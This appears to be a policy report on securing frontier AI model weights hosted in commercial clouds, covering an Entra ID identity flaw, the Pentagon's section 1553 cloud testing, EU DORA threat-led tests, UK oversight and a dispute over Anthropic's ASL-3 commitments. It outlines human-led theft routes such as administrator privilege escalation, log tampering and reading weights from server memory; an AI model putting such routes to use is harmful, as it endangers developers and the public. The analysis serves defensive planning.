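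The flaw in Entra ID was potentially much worse for a developer with weights in Azure. Mollema explains that global administrators can give themselves rights over everything their organisation rents in Azure. An intruder posing as a global administrator could have granted itself permission to read the weights and then downloaded them. Copying two terabytes at one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, far less than the six weeks or more that Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes.

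This theft would have been easier to notice than someone reading the directory, because granting the permission should have left an entry in the developer's logs and the download would have been large. The log entry, though, would have looked much like the work of a real administrator. Stopping the theft in time would have depended on the developer's own alarms, and on whether an administrator could switch them off.

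Some copies of the weights would have been harder to reach. A global administrator at the developer has no automatic rights in AWS or Google Cloud. But many organisations use one identity service for all their logins, and if the developer's staff signed in to those clouds through Entra ID, an intruder could have done the same. Copies that a provider runs in its own account, as AWS does for Bedrock, are also outside the developer's tenancy. To reach copies held by Microsoft, the intruder would have had to attack Microsoft's own tenancies. Mollema thought one of these would be among the first to be compromised, because Microsoft's consultants are guests in so many customers' tenancies. Microsoft keeps its production systems separate from its corporate network, so control of that tenancy might still not have given access to the weights.

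Unlike an attack on the hypervisor, identity access doesn't let anyone read a server's memory directly. But an administrator can usually change the settings of the developer's virtual machines, and may be able to log in to them that way and reach the weights in memory.

Attackers already use the last part of this route. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes intruders who had stolen the identities that applications use to log in to Azure. Apparently with the help of AI agents, the intruders surveyed the resources those identities could reach, deleted some of those resources and collected more credentials. They did not need a flaw in Entra ID, because the identities were genuine.

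A developer can rehearse that part by giving its red team a global administrator's account in the kind of simulated theft that all three providers allow. The exercise shows how much the developer would lose if Entra ID had another missing check, though not whether it has one. The developer can reduce that loss by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, through a system that Entra ID doesn't control.

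## The Pentagon's attempt to test commercial clouds

The US Department of Defense has tried for years to get permission to run test attacks on cloud providers' own infrastructure, which an AI developer might also want from its host. At the end of 2022, Congress told the department to insist on that permission wherever a commercial cloud holds classified data. By March 2026, the Pentagon's testing office had publicly reported one test under the law, and its findings are secret.

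### Contracts that kept the testers out

The testing office is called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). It judges whether military equipment works in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the head of the department. Its Cyber Assessment Program pays for military red teams to attack the armed forces' own networks, mostly during exercises.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, a chapter on the fiscal year ending in September 2021, warned that the Pentagon was storing highly sensitive, classified data in commercial clouds. The Pentagon's contracts did not allow it to independently assess the infrastructure the vendors owned. DOT&E wanted the Pentagon to renegotiate those contracts so that its red teams could attack the infrastructure as a real enemy would.

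The Pentagon was already testing its own use of the cloud. That year, DOT&E ran 15 security assessments to help officials decide how to set up Office 365, Microsoft's online office software. It also assessed a Microsoft program that protects individual computers, and partly because of the good results, the Pentagon decided to put the program on all the Navy's machines. The Pentagon could learn how to use Microsoft's products more safely, but it had no independent evidence of how well Microsoft's own servers would withstand an attack.

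Several large contractors offered a compromise in which military testers would work alongside the contractors' own red teams. DOT&E called this a positive first step but not equivalent to an independent test. In a joint test, the contractor's team knows the system and can stop an attack that is about to cause damage. But the contractor can also steer the testers away from anything it doesn't want them to find.

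A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 repeated the complaint about contracts in almost the same words. By then the office was working with AWS to plan assessments of AWS's cloud infrastructure and events where Pentagon and AWS defenders could learn how the other side detected attacks. AWS's published rules forbid customers from testing its infrastructure, so the company was apparently willing to discuss an exception before any law required one.

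### What Congress required

Congress acted on DOT&E's request in section 1553 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA’s cloud cyber-testing provision marks another hefty DOD compliance lift, analyst says*, the section required the Pentagon to work with industry on a policy for "independent, threat-realistic assessments" of commercial clouds that store or process classified data. It also required cloud contracts to let the Pentagon enter and test all systems that hold such data.

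This right is much stronger than any the large providers give their ordinary customers. It covers the infrastructure as well as what the Pentagon installs on it, so it should extend to the hypervisor and the control plane wherever classified data depends on them. But it applies only to classified data, so a provider can comply by opening a separate cloud built for government secrets while keeping its ordinary data centres closed to testers. The section gives no rights to private companies, including AI developers.

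In December 2022 the Pentagon chose AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a $9 billion arrangement for buying cloud services directly from the providers. The arrangement only lets the four companies compete for individual orders, so the Pentagon can in principle favour whichever accepts its security terms. Alex Rossino, an analyst at the research firm Deltek, expected the Pentagon to write the new testing clauses into those orders.

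Rossino told Nextgov/FCW that older contracts would be harder to deal with. The Pentagon would have to check dozens of them, perhaps hundreds, to see whether they met the new requirement. It also had to decide whether one of its own offices or an outside firm would do the testing.

A few months after the law passed, David McKeown, then the Pentagon's acting principal deputy chief information officer, said he hoped it would let him look inside the providers "from a red-team perspective" (Defense One, *The Pentagon Wants to Peer Inside Its Cloud Providers' Infrastructure*). He worried about the hypervisor, because anyone who broke into it could have "the keys to the kingdom" on the Pentagon's side.

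McKeown's example was much milder. The Pentagon could scan the providers' internet addresses from outside and tell the providers about any exposed weaknesses. This is useful, but criminals scan those addresses all the time, and an outside scan can't show whether a customer could escape from a virtual machine.

McKeown also said that providers had not pushed back much so far, but he was talking about clouds they had custom-built for the Pentagon. Providers can agree to tests there more easily because a mistake by the testers is much less likely to disrupt other customers. Most of an AI developer's serving copies probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres, where the provider has more reason to refuse.

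One of the leaks behind the Pentagon's new interest occurred in February 2023, when a US Special Operations Command server exposed sensitive emails because it had no password. The leak did not involve the hypervisor, and setting a password is usually the customer's job. McKeown acknowledged that the Pentagon had not done especially well at building and defending its own systems, so moving to a commercial cloud may still have made its data safer overall.

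### The first test under the law

The Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contracts and the new law both required independent assessments of commercial clouds. But DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2023 reported that the Pentagon had still been unable to conduct them because it had limited access to the providers' proprietary infrastructure.

DOT&E did not explain who had limited the access or what the Pentagon had asked for. A provider may have refused, the two sides may not have agreed on rules for a test, or much of the data may still have been under older contracts. The law had been in force for only about nine months when the fiscal year ended. The report is therefore weak evidence that the providers were defying the law, though it is good evidence that a contractual right to test isn't enough to make a test happen.

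DOT&E did complete two related assessments that year. The Pentagon was paying four commercial providers to build "zero trust" environments, which check that every request for data is legitimate because their designers assume an intruder is already inside. Both assessments covered one provider's environment, and DOT&E planned to examine others the following year.

An assessment of this kind can show whether someone who has broken into one account can move on to others, but it reveals less about the layers underneath. The software that enforces zero-trust rules may run in a virtual machine, and an intruder in the hypervisor could read that machine's memory without being subject to those rules.

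The first test under section 1553 took place between April and June 2024. According to DOT&E's *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*, the target was the cloud infrastructure of DoD365-Sec, a version of Office 365 on the Pentagon's network for secret information. The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), a military testing organisation, carried out the test. DOT&E approved the plan in advance and observed the testing.

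The testers also assessed the system that identifies users on the secret network. This was sensible because the stolen Microsoft key and the flaw Mollema found both involved identity services. But DOT&E did not publish which layers JITC attacked or how long the test lasted. "Cloud infrastructure" could mean that the testers tried to escape to Microsoft's hypervisor, or that they concentrated on the servers running the office software.

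The Pentagon had also planned for JITC to do an early assessment of how well DoD365-Sec worked in practice, but the programme office decided not to test it before putting it into use. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides much of the Pentagon's shared computing, had not paid for tests of several other systems. These were the Pentagon's own decisions, so the providers were not the only obstacle to testing.

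DOT&E recommended "comprehensive" testing of the Pentagon's secure clouds under section 1553. The introduction to its *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) still described testing in commercial clouds as a challenge.

### Fewer people to watch the tests

The Pentagon restructured DOT&E in 2025 and cut its testing workforce. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, shows the effects. In August 2025 JITC tested another version of the Pentagon's Office 365, this one certified for sensitive but unclassified data. DOT&E was too short of staff to send an observer and planned to read JITC's report instead.

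An outside observer matters because JITC gets much of its funding from DISA, which also runs the office software programme. The observer can see whether the testers gave up early or agreed to leave a difficult system alone. This is a realistic concern, because when DOT&E reviewed tests of military systems in general, one problem it found was that some networks were off limits to cyber testers. A written report may mention such limits, but its readers have to rely on the account of the people who accepted them.

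The shortage affected other work too. JITC ran a large trial of medical software in mid-2025. DOT&E commented on early drafts of the plan but did not approve the final version or attend the trial, because it was short of staff after the restructuring. It now intends to study which skills the department's testing workforce has lost. It also says the Pentagon's cyber testers need more expertise in cloud systems.

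The 2026 report contains much less about commercial clouds than earlier reports did. Its chapter on shared computing repeats four of the previous year's five recommendations and omits the one on section 1553. The Cyber Assessment Program's chapters for fiscal 2022 and 2023 listed "commercial cloud assessments" among each year's special projects without describing them, but the chapter for fiscal 2025 does not list them.

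The evidence that the cuts caused this is mixed. The Cyber Assessment Program supported more than 70 events in fiscal 2025, up from 49 in fiscal 2022, so it had plenty of work. Five of its special projects appear only as "other", and one of them could have involved a cloud. Officials may also have moved the subject into classified reports. The clearest effect of the staff shortage on cloud testing is the missing observer in August 2025.

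DOT&E still warns that the armed forces' growing use of the cloud concentrates the risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. JITC also planned to test, in fiscal 2026, a new system that Australia, Britain and the United States will use to share classified work.

### How hard the Pentagon's testers can try

A legal right to test a hypervisor is of little use without testers who can attack it well. In fiscal 2021, DOT&E compared the Pentagon's red teams with what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers. The red teams usually had fewer tools and less refined techniques than those attackers, and too little time. Unrealistic rules also restricted them, and their attacks often lacked a coherent plan from beginning to end.

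Time is the easiest of these problems to fix. An ordinary exercise lasts one or two weeks, which gives testers little chance to study a network quietly, so DOT&E also pays for longer operations. In fiscal 2021, a staff shortage made these, by its own account, more "part-time" than persistent. By fiscal 2023, it was able to run an operation lasting about six months, with three red teams working against several military headquarters.

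Skilled people have been harder to find. DOT&E reported in fiscal 2022 that many of the Pentagon's best operators were leaving for private companies that offered high salaries and remote work. A year later, DOT&E expected the losses to take many years to repair. An AI developer, by contrast, can afford to hire the people the Pentagon is losing.

Secrecy also makes the tests less realistic. Intelligence agencies classify much of what they know about foreign attackers so highly that the testers can't use it. A private red team has even less access to it. But public research, such as VUSec's, also describes methods that work against commercial clouds.

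Results on military networks show why a failed attack is hard to interpret. In fiscal 2022, red teams at two or more commands could not get any further even after DOT&E had arranged for them to start inside the network. DOT&E credited better defences, which is plausible because defenders receive advice after every assessment and usually do better the next time. But the red teams were also losing experienced people during the same period, which would make their attacks fail more often. If a provider says that nobody escaped from its hypervisor, a developer should ask who tried and how skilled they were.

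### The engineers in China

In 2025, ProPublica revealed that engineers in China were helping Microsoft maintain Pentagon systems under the supervision of "digital escorts" in the United States. This is the best-known weakness in how a provider staffed the Pentagon's cloud, and it came to light through reporting rather than testing.

The escorts were meant to make the arrangement safe, but an escort can stop a harmful change only by recognising it, which is difficult if the engineer understands the system better. The engineer might get such a change made through a plausible maintenance request, without finding a flaw in the hypervisor or stealing a password.

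A red team could have tested the escorts' supervision safely by having a member pose as an engineer and ask an escort to make a harmless but clearly unauthorised change. If the escort had gone ahead, the Pentagon would have learned that the supervision didn't work. But the testers would have had to know that the escorts existed, and Microsoft had not told the Pentagon that it was using engineers in China.

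This limits any right to test, including the one in section 1553. Testers tend to attack the systems they know about, and most of what they know comes from the provider. A developer negotiating with a host should therefore ask for both permission to test and a duty on the provider to disclose who maintains the servers and from which countries. The provider should also have to report changes, because an answer that is accurate at signing may be out of date a year later.

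### What an AI developer could ask for

The largest AI developers spend more on these providers than the Pentagon's contract is worth. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to about $276 billion, roughly thirty times the value of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. The comparison is rough, because the Pentagon also buys cloud services in other ways and the contracts cover different periods. Still, a customer of Anthropic's size should be able to get them to seriously consider a request to test their clouds, even though the Pentagon needed an act of Congress.

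The timing of the request matters as much as the money. Anthropic has already committed to those minimums, so it can't credibly threaten to take that spending elsewhere. It has more influence when a provider wants its next order. The Pentagon's contract makes four companies compete for each piece of work. A developer could create similar competition by telling its hosts that it will buy new capacity from whichever one allows a test of the hypervisor. This will work less well if computing is so scarce that the developer has to take whatever it can get.

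A provider that obstructs the Pentagon risks trouble with Congress, but it is within its rights to turn down a developer's request. The developer therefore has to get everything it needs into the contract, including what happens if the provider agrees to a test and then keeps postponing it. Given the Pentagon's experience in fiscal 2023, the contract should set a date for the test and name the layers that the testers may attack. The developer should also set aside money and people for testing, because some of the Pentagon's own tests did not take place for lack of them.

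DOT&E's reports describe several kinds of test that would suit a developer. The military runs them on its own networks and buildings.

| Test | What happens | What a developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent operation | Red teams work inside a network for months | Whether an intruder could stay hidden long enough to find the weights |
| Close-access mission | Testers try to enter a secure building and then get into its networks | Whether the data centre's physical security works |
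| Purple team | Attackers and defenders share what they find, and the defenders fix flaws almost immediately | Which flaws exist, but not whether the defenders would notice a real thief |
| Full-spectrum assessment | Testers examine buildings, networks and staff together, including by phishing | How weaknesses in different layers could combine |

DOT&E's teams carried out nine close-access missions in fiscal 2025 and found physical weaknesses at several military sites that would have let an attacker into the networks. The usual bans rule out this kind of testing. Commercial data centres may be better guarded, but no comparable results for them are public. The full-spectrum assessment is also new for the military. The Army began one on its own testing organisation in fiscal 2025 and will be the first armed service to conduct one.

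A purple-team exercise is probably the easiest test to negotiate. The provider's defenders take part throughout, so they can stop anything dangerous, and the provider gets its flaws fixed. It resembles the joint tests that contractors offered the Pentagon in 2021. DOT&E was right that a joint test can't replace an independent one, but a developer that has never tested its host's hypervisor would learn a lot from it. The developer and the provider could then agree to a second test that the defenders aren't warned about.

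In fiscal 2025 DOT&E judged whether 12 military systems could survive an attack, and six fell short, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Those systems were not commercial clouds, and their developers had presumably tested them too. A cloud provider that expects a similar result has a reason to refuse independent testing, though its customers have an equally good reason to request it.

### Secret results

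DOT&E issued a classified report on the DoD365-Sec test in December 2024. The public can't tell whether the testers took over the system, failed to get in or never tried to attack the hypervisor. Someone choosing a host for model weights can conclude only that the Pentagon tested some part of one secret Microsoft cloud in 2024.

Keeping the details secret makes sense because a list of unrepaired flaws in a cloud that holds military secrets would be very useful to an enemy. Other customers may still benefit from the test. If the testers found a mistake in code that Microsoft also uses in its commercial cloud, the company could have fixed it everywhere without explaining why. But the secret cloud may differ from the commercial one, and customers can't know which findings, if any, apply to the servers they rent.

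The secrecy also makes section 1553 hard to judge. There has been no second public test, which could mean that the Pentagon lost interest, ran out of staff, or now does this work regularly without disclosing it. Members of Congress with the right clearances may know. An AI developer that does classified work for the government could ask for a briefing, but it might not be able to act openly on what it heard.

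DOT&E has sometimes published a verdict while keeping the details classified. For example, it examined the system that issues the Pentagon's digital certificates, which prove the identity of people and machines on its networks. DOT&E says publicly that the part managing login tokens on the secret network could survive an attacker of moderate ability, but the part issuing certificates to machines could not. Some of the supporting details are in a classified annex. Users can therefore learn which part to worry about without attackers getting much help.

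A developer could ask its cloud provider for the same kind of verdict on each layer that the testers attacked. The contract should specify who may see the results. Otherwise the provider could agree to a rigorous test and then forbid the developer to share the results with its customers, its insurers or the government.

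## European and British financial regulators' power to have cloud providers tested

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, official text on EUR-Lex), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to arrange test attacks on their own live systems. Those attacks can extend to the clouds the firms rent. Unlike the Pentagon's right to test, which covers only classified data, DORA covers ordinary commercial services. DORA is probably the best existing model for making a cloud provider accept an independent attack.

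### Which firms must arrange a test

Under DORA, all but the smallest financial firms must test the systems behind their critical functions every year, with ordinary methods such as scans and penetration tests. Selected firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. This is a red-team attack on live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers. A public authority oversees the test and can ask a firm to test more or less often.

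*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025), a technical standard that supplements DORA, sets out the details. It follows TIBER-EU, a framework for red-team tests that the ECB, the EU's central bank, first published in 2018 (ECB, 2025). The authorities must normally select for testing clearing houses, banks whose failure could damage the financial system, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The largest stock exchanges and insurers also have to take part. An authority can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test.

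The firm chooses which critical functions, such as payments or trading, to include, and the authority checks the choice. The firm must then identify the systems that support those functions, including any it has outsourced.

DORA also sets terms for financial firms' contracts with cloud providers. If the provider supports a critical function, the contract must require it to take part and cooperate fully in the firm's threat-led tests. The contract must also give the firm the right to enter, inspect and audit, although the two sides can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. An AI developer that rents from the same provider gets none of these terms unless it negotiates for them.

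### How the attack works

The firm first hires an outside company to find out who might attack it and how, which usually takes about four weeks. The firm then chooses at least three attack scenarios, with advice from the testers and the authority. Together, they must cover interrupted services, corrupted data and stolen secrets. One scenario may involve a threat that nobody has seen yet.

DORA and the technical standard restrict who may act as tester. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and two more testers with at least two years each. The team must supply five references, carry insurance, and be able to write exploits, break into buildings and deceive staff. A firm may use its own employees if the authority approves, but it must hire outsiders for at least every third test. The large banks that the European Central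 Bank supervises must always use outsiders.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Only the testers, the authority and a small "control team" know about it. The defenders, who can include the cloud provider's staff as well as the firm's, do not. The testers try to reach agreed targets called flags, such as access to a payment system.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network. This would be very useful in a test of a cloud, because a team that failed to escape from a virtual machine could receive access to the server underneath, then find out how much further it could get and whether the provider noticed.

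A bank's testers are unlikely to develop a new attack on a hypervisor in their 12 weeks, because they have to spread that time over at least three scenarios. The VUSec researchers needed months to turn known processor flaws into a working leak. Twelve weeks is still longer than an ordinary Pentagon exercise, which lasts one or two weeks, and FedRAMP set no minimum length.

Testers may not have the skills to test hypervisors either. The technical standard requires long experience of red teaming but none with hypervisors. A group like VUSec might lack the five required references, although in exceptional circumstances a firm can hire testers who don't meet all the criteria. Suitable testers are already scarce. The Bank of Italy identified a shortage of skilled professionals in the Italian market in May 2026, according to *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks*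 (2026) by Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA.

### Who receives the results

A test can take more than a year. The firm has up to six months after the authority's notice to define the scope. The intelligence work, the attack and the joint review can then take another six months, after which the firm writes its summary.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | The testers, within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | The control team, then the defenders and the authority's test managers |
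| Defenders' report | The defenders, within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | The control team, then the testers and the test managers |
| Summary of findings and repair plan | The firm, within 8 weeks of the authority accepting both reports | The authority |
| Attestation | The authority | The firm, which passes it on to its supervisor |

The attestation confirms that the test followed the rules, not that the defenders did well. It lists the dates, the functions tested and any cloud providers that took part, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test without repeating it.

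The provider can learn the results through any of its staff on the control team or among the defenders. Its other customers have no right to see these documents. If a bank's testers found a way into the hypervisor on a server type that an AI developer also rents, the developer would benefit from the repair but might never learn that it had been exposed.

The authority may not hold all the details either, because it can ask for reports that omit sensitive information. In its 2024 response to a consultation on the standard, AWS asked that regulators share information about vulnerabilities with each other only through secure channels and on a need-to-know basis. This is sensible, because a foreign intelligence service could search a regulator's archive of such reports for a way into Europe's banks and their clouds.

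### Pooled testing

If three banks ran their payments on the same cloud and each included it in its own test, three teams would attack the provider's control plane at different times. DORA allows the banks to share one test instead. The provider contracts with an outside tester, one bank directs the work, and the test counts for all three.

Pooled testing is meant to be an exception. According to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), an unofficial copy of the rules with their explanatory notes, a pooled test is allowed only if a provider's part in an ordinary test could reasonably be expected to harm its service to customers not covered by DORA, or expose their data. The firm and the provider must also agree to the pooled test in writing.

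This condition protects customers, including AI developers, from disruption by a bank's testers, but not from theft. Those running a pooled test do not have to find out whether a developer's model weights would be safe.

The technical standard requires at least one scenario in a pooled test to include the provider's "relevant underlying ICT systems, processes, and technologies". It sets no such minimum for a bank testing alone, so a pooled test is more likely to reach the layers closed to customers.

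The hypervisor and the control plane clearly fit that description if a bank's payments depend on them. The website through which customers manage their accounts also fits, though it is much less sensitive, and a provider might prefer that testers start there. The standard doesn't mention any of these layers, and it neither requires nor rules out phishing the provider's engineers. The banks, their testers and the authority that approves the plan decide which layers to test and whether to use phishing.

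The provider signs the tester's contract, so the tester may hope for more work from the company it is attacking. FedRAMP's assessors have the same conflict of interest. DORA offers somewhat better protection, because a bank directs the test and the authority can reject a tester or an inadequate plan.

The large providers like pooled testing. Google Cloud's *EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* says the company will take part in threat-led tests "by facilitating pooled testing", which it considers the best way to manage the risk to other customers. Pooling is reasonable for servers that several customers share, but Google has turned DORA's exception into its general policy. A bank that rents entire servers for its own use could argue that testing them doesn't meet the condition for pooling.

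AWS also prefers pooled tests. It wants providers to have a bigger role in planning them, because providers know which attacks are realistic and how to avoid damaging customers' data. AWS surely knows its own systems better than a bank does, but it could also steer the testers towards parts it had already strengthened.

Microsoft's *Primary areas for customer consideration under DORA* says that the company's penetration-testing programme already enables customers to do these tests, and refers them to its ordinary rules. Those rules are adequate for a bank attacking its own Azure tenancy, but they would not allow a complete attack on Azure itself, because testers who get in must stop at once. Microsoft would have to waive the rules for a pooled test.

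### No public test of a large cloud's lower layers

There appears to be no published account of a threat-led test that reached the hypervisor, control plane or staff of AWS, Microsoft or Google. Google's page on DORA describes how the company will take part in threat-led testing but doesn't mention a completed test.

This is weak evidence that none has taken place. Participants are supposed to use code names and tell only the people who need to know, and DORA doesn't require anyone to publish the results. European banks also ran TIBER-EU tests for years before DORA applied, and some of those tests may have included a cloud.

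The technical standard came into force only in July 2025, and a test can take more than a year, so many firms may not have finished their first one under the new rules. A pooled test also needs agreement among several banks and a provider.

### What EU overseers can demand from the providers

DORA also puts critical providers under direct supervision, separately from the banks' tests. The EU's three financial supervisors published the first list of these providers on 18 November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The list has 19 providers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

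The list published by PwC Legal includes Equinix, which runs data centres, and the European companies through which AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft sell their services. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also lists Oracle. CoreWeave, Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the 19 companies listed. The supervisors chose companies that many financial firms depend on and would find hard to replace, so a small host could hold extremely valuable model weights without qualifying.

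One of the three supervisors acts as Lead Overseer for each critical provider. The Lead Overseer examines how well the provider manages its risks, including the physical security of its data centres and how it tests its own systems. It can demand contracts, security audits and incident reports, question the provider's representatives, and ask for records of telephone and data traffic. Its inspectors can enter the provider's premises and seal them for as long as the inspection requires.

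A Lead Overseer should therefore be able to read the reports of a provider's internal red team, which customers rarely see. This may be the most valuable power in DORA for finding out whether the lower layers get serious testing. The overseer has no duty to share what it learns with an AI developer.

A provider that refuses to cooperate can face a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a provider with sales of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total.

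DORA does not list carrying out a test attack among the Lead Overseer's powers. The overseer could recommend that a provider commission one, but could not fine the provider for refusing. The provider would have 60 days to agree or explain its refusal. If the explanation is inadequate, the overseer normally names the provider in public. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using the service, but this threat is less convincing because the supervisors chose these providers partly for being hard to replace.

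The Lead Overseer's powers are also weaker outside the EU. It can inspect a data centre in a non-EU country only if the provider consents, that country's authorities don't object, and the inspection relates directly to services for EU financial firms. A large training cluster in the United States would usually fail the last condition.

### Britain's critical third parties

Britain has a similar system for supervising providers directly. The Treasury decides which companies are "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them together. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the relevant AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle companies as the first four, which came under the regime on 13 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates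 first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) predicts that more will follow.

The British list is much shorter than the EU's, but it covers the same large American clouds. British and EU regulators signed a memorandum in January 2026 to coordinate their oversight, so they may be able to avoid asking a provider for the same evidence twice.

The British regime is mainly meant to keep financial services running. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* says that the regulators can require scenario testing, incident reports, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts. Scenario testing could mean rehearsing the loss of a data centre, which is very different from sending a red team into one. The Treasury's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026), says that the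 regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for these companies. It doesn't mention test attacks, and it is uncertain whether the power to make rules is broad enough to require them.

British oversight applies only to the systemic services that a provider sells to the financial sector. Stealing a developer's model weights without interrupting any bank's service would not cause the kind of harm the regime is meant to prevent.

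### A test with model weights as the target

A DORA test could already bring testers close to a model's weights by accident. Suppose a bank checks payments for fraud with an AI model that it rents through AWS's Bedrock service. If the bank treats those checks as critical, its testers may have to consider the servers that run the model. A successful tester might gain access to a machine with the weights in its memory.

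But the bank would have chosen flags that matter to it, such as changing the outcome of a fraud check. Its testers would have no reason to test whether they could copy two terabytes of weights without anyone noticing. A law meant to protect weights would have to make copying them the flag. The testers could try to copy a decoy file that is stored and loaded in the same way as the real weights.

Lawmakers would also have to decide whom the law protects. DORA requires banks to test because a bank's failure could damage the wider financial system. Similarly, the theft of an AI developer's weights would cost the developer money, but it could also harm people with no connection to the company if a hostile state used the model against them. The developer may therefore spend less on testing than the public would want. It makes sense to put the duty to test on the developer, and to require its hosts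 to accept a cooperation clause like the one DORA requires in banks' contracts.

This leaves out developers that own their data centres. Google hosts its own models, so there is no cloud customer to protect and no rental contract to amend. DORA addresses a similar problem by allowing several firms in one financial group to hold a joint test when they depend on the same technology company within the group. One scenario must include that company's underlying systems. An AI law could treat Google's cloud division the same way and require outside testers.

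| | Under DORA | In a version for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who must arrange the test | Financial firms important to the system | Developers of the most capable models, including those with their own data centres |
| Flag | Control of a critical function, or its data | A decoy copy of the weights |
| Provider's duty | Cooperate, under the bank's contract | The same, for every host that holds a copy |
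| Source of intelligence | An outside company | An outside company, with help from government agencies |
| Authority | A financial regulator or central bank | A body that knows both AI systems and state hackers |

Pooled tests would make sense here too, since AWS hosts models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Deciding who directs the test is difficult, because a developer in charge would learn about weaknesses in the machines that hold its rival's weights. If Google Cloud were tested, the provider would also be a rival of the developers. A neutral organisation could direct the test and give each developer only the findings that affect it.

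### Who could order such a test

Financial regulators have relevant experience, but their powers over cloud providers extend only to services for financial firms. The House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first four companies designated all sell cloud services. Designating an AI developer would let the regulators examine whether banks could rely on its models, which is a separate question from whether a spy could steal them.

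The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate the model itself, including through access to source code. The Commission could reasonably ask a developer how it knows that its host is secure. But the Act, as adopted, doesn't include threat-led tests like DORA's or require the host to let a developer's testers attack the hypervisor.

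The EU's general cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, applies to cloud providers whoever their customers are, and DORA leaves it in place. Under NIS2, national authorities can inspect large providers, order security audits and run scans. These powers could cover a server that holds weights, but they do not extend to a 12-week covert simulated attack.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft, but it gives no official the power to have a red team test a developer's cloud provider. No federal AI law seems to grant that power either.

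An American law would probably achieve more than a European one, because many of the data centres and all three of the largest providers are American. The EU could require tests of the copies of model weights that serve European users, but it would need cooperation from the provider and the US government to test copies elsewhere. A thief could target a copy in a data centre that the tests didn't cover.

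## Anthropic's security promises and the companies that host its models

No official yet has the power to order a red team to try to steal model weights from an ordinary commercial cloud, so outsiders must mostly rely on developers' promises. Anthropic made unusually specific ones in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking these promises because it couldn't protect its weights from the companies that host them. Two people at Anthropic replied, and their replies don't fully agree. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and removed the disputed wording.

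### Habryka's case

The dispute concerns version 2.2 of the policy, which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Under it, Anthropic applied protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to models that might significantly help someone with a basic science degree make weapons of mass destruction. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could run it without the filters that block dangerous requests.

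Anthropic promised that under ASL-3 it would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included criminals, terrorists, Anthropic's own employees and "corporate espionage teams". The promise excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. It therefore did not cover a foreign intelligence service breaking into a cloud provider to steal Claude's weights.

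In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka worries that the hosts themselves could steal the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in many of their data centres, and all three compete with Anthropic. A senior executive at one of them could order a team to take the weights. With that backing, the team could alter the access logs, or arrange for a new copy of the model to start on a server of its choice, and then read the weights out of the server's memory. Anthropic would probably not notice. Habryka doubts it has cameras in those buildings, and it would have little way to check any logs the host gave it.

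Reading the memory is the hardest step. As evidence that a competent team could do it, Habryka cites a paper in which Anthropic described how to run models on hardware that keeps its operator out. Most of the measures in that paper were not standard practice in data centres, so Habryka infers that Anthropic's hosts had not adopted them all. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since Anthropic may have negotiated protections that it doesn't disclose.

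AWS would reply that nobody on its staff can log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory. That is a good answer to the threat from a curious engineer, but a weaker one to the threat from an executive, who might be able to direct the people who design the servers and sign their firmware.

Anthropic could also have argued that companies as capable as Amazon and Google belong among the ten or so groups it had excluded. Habryka thinks this would stretch the wording. Anthropic described those groups as able to develop new attacks from flaws nobody else knows about, and a host with physical access to the machine doesn't need such attacks. If Amazon and Google counted, so would many other organisations with similar skills, and the list would be much longer than ten.

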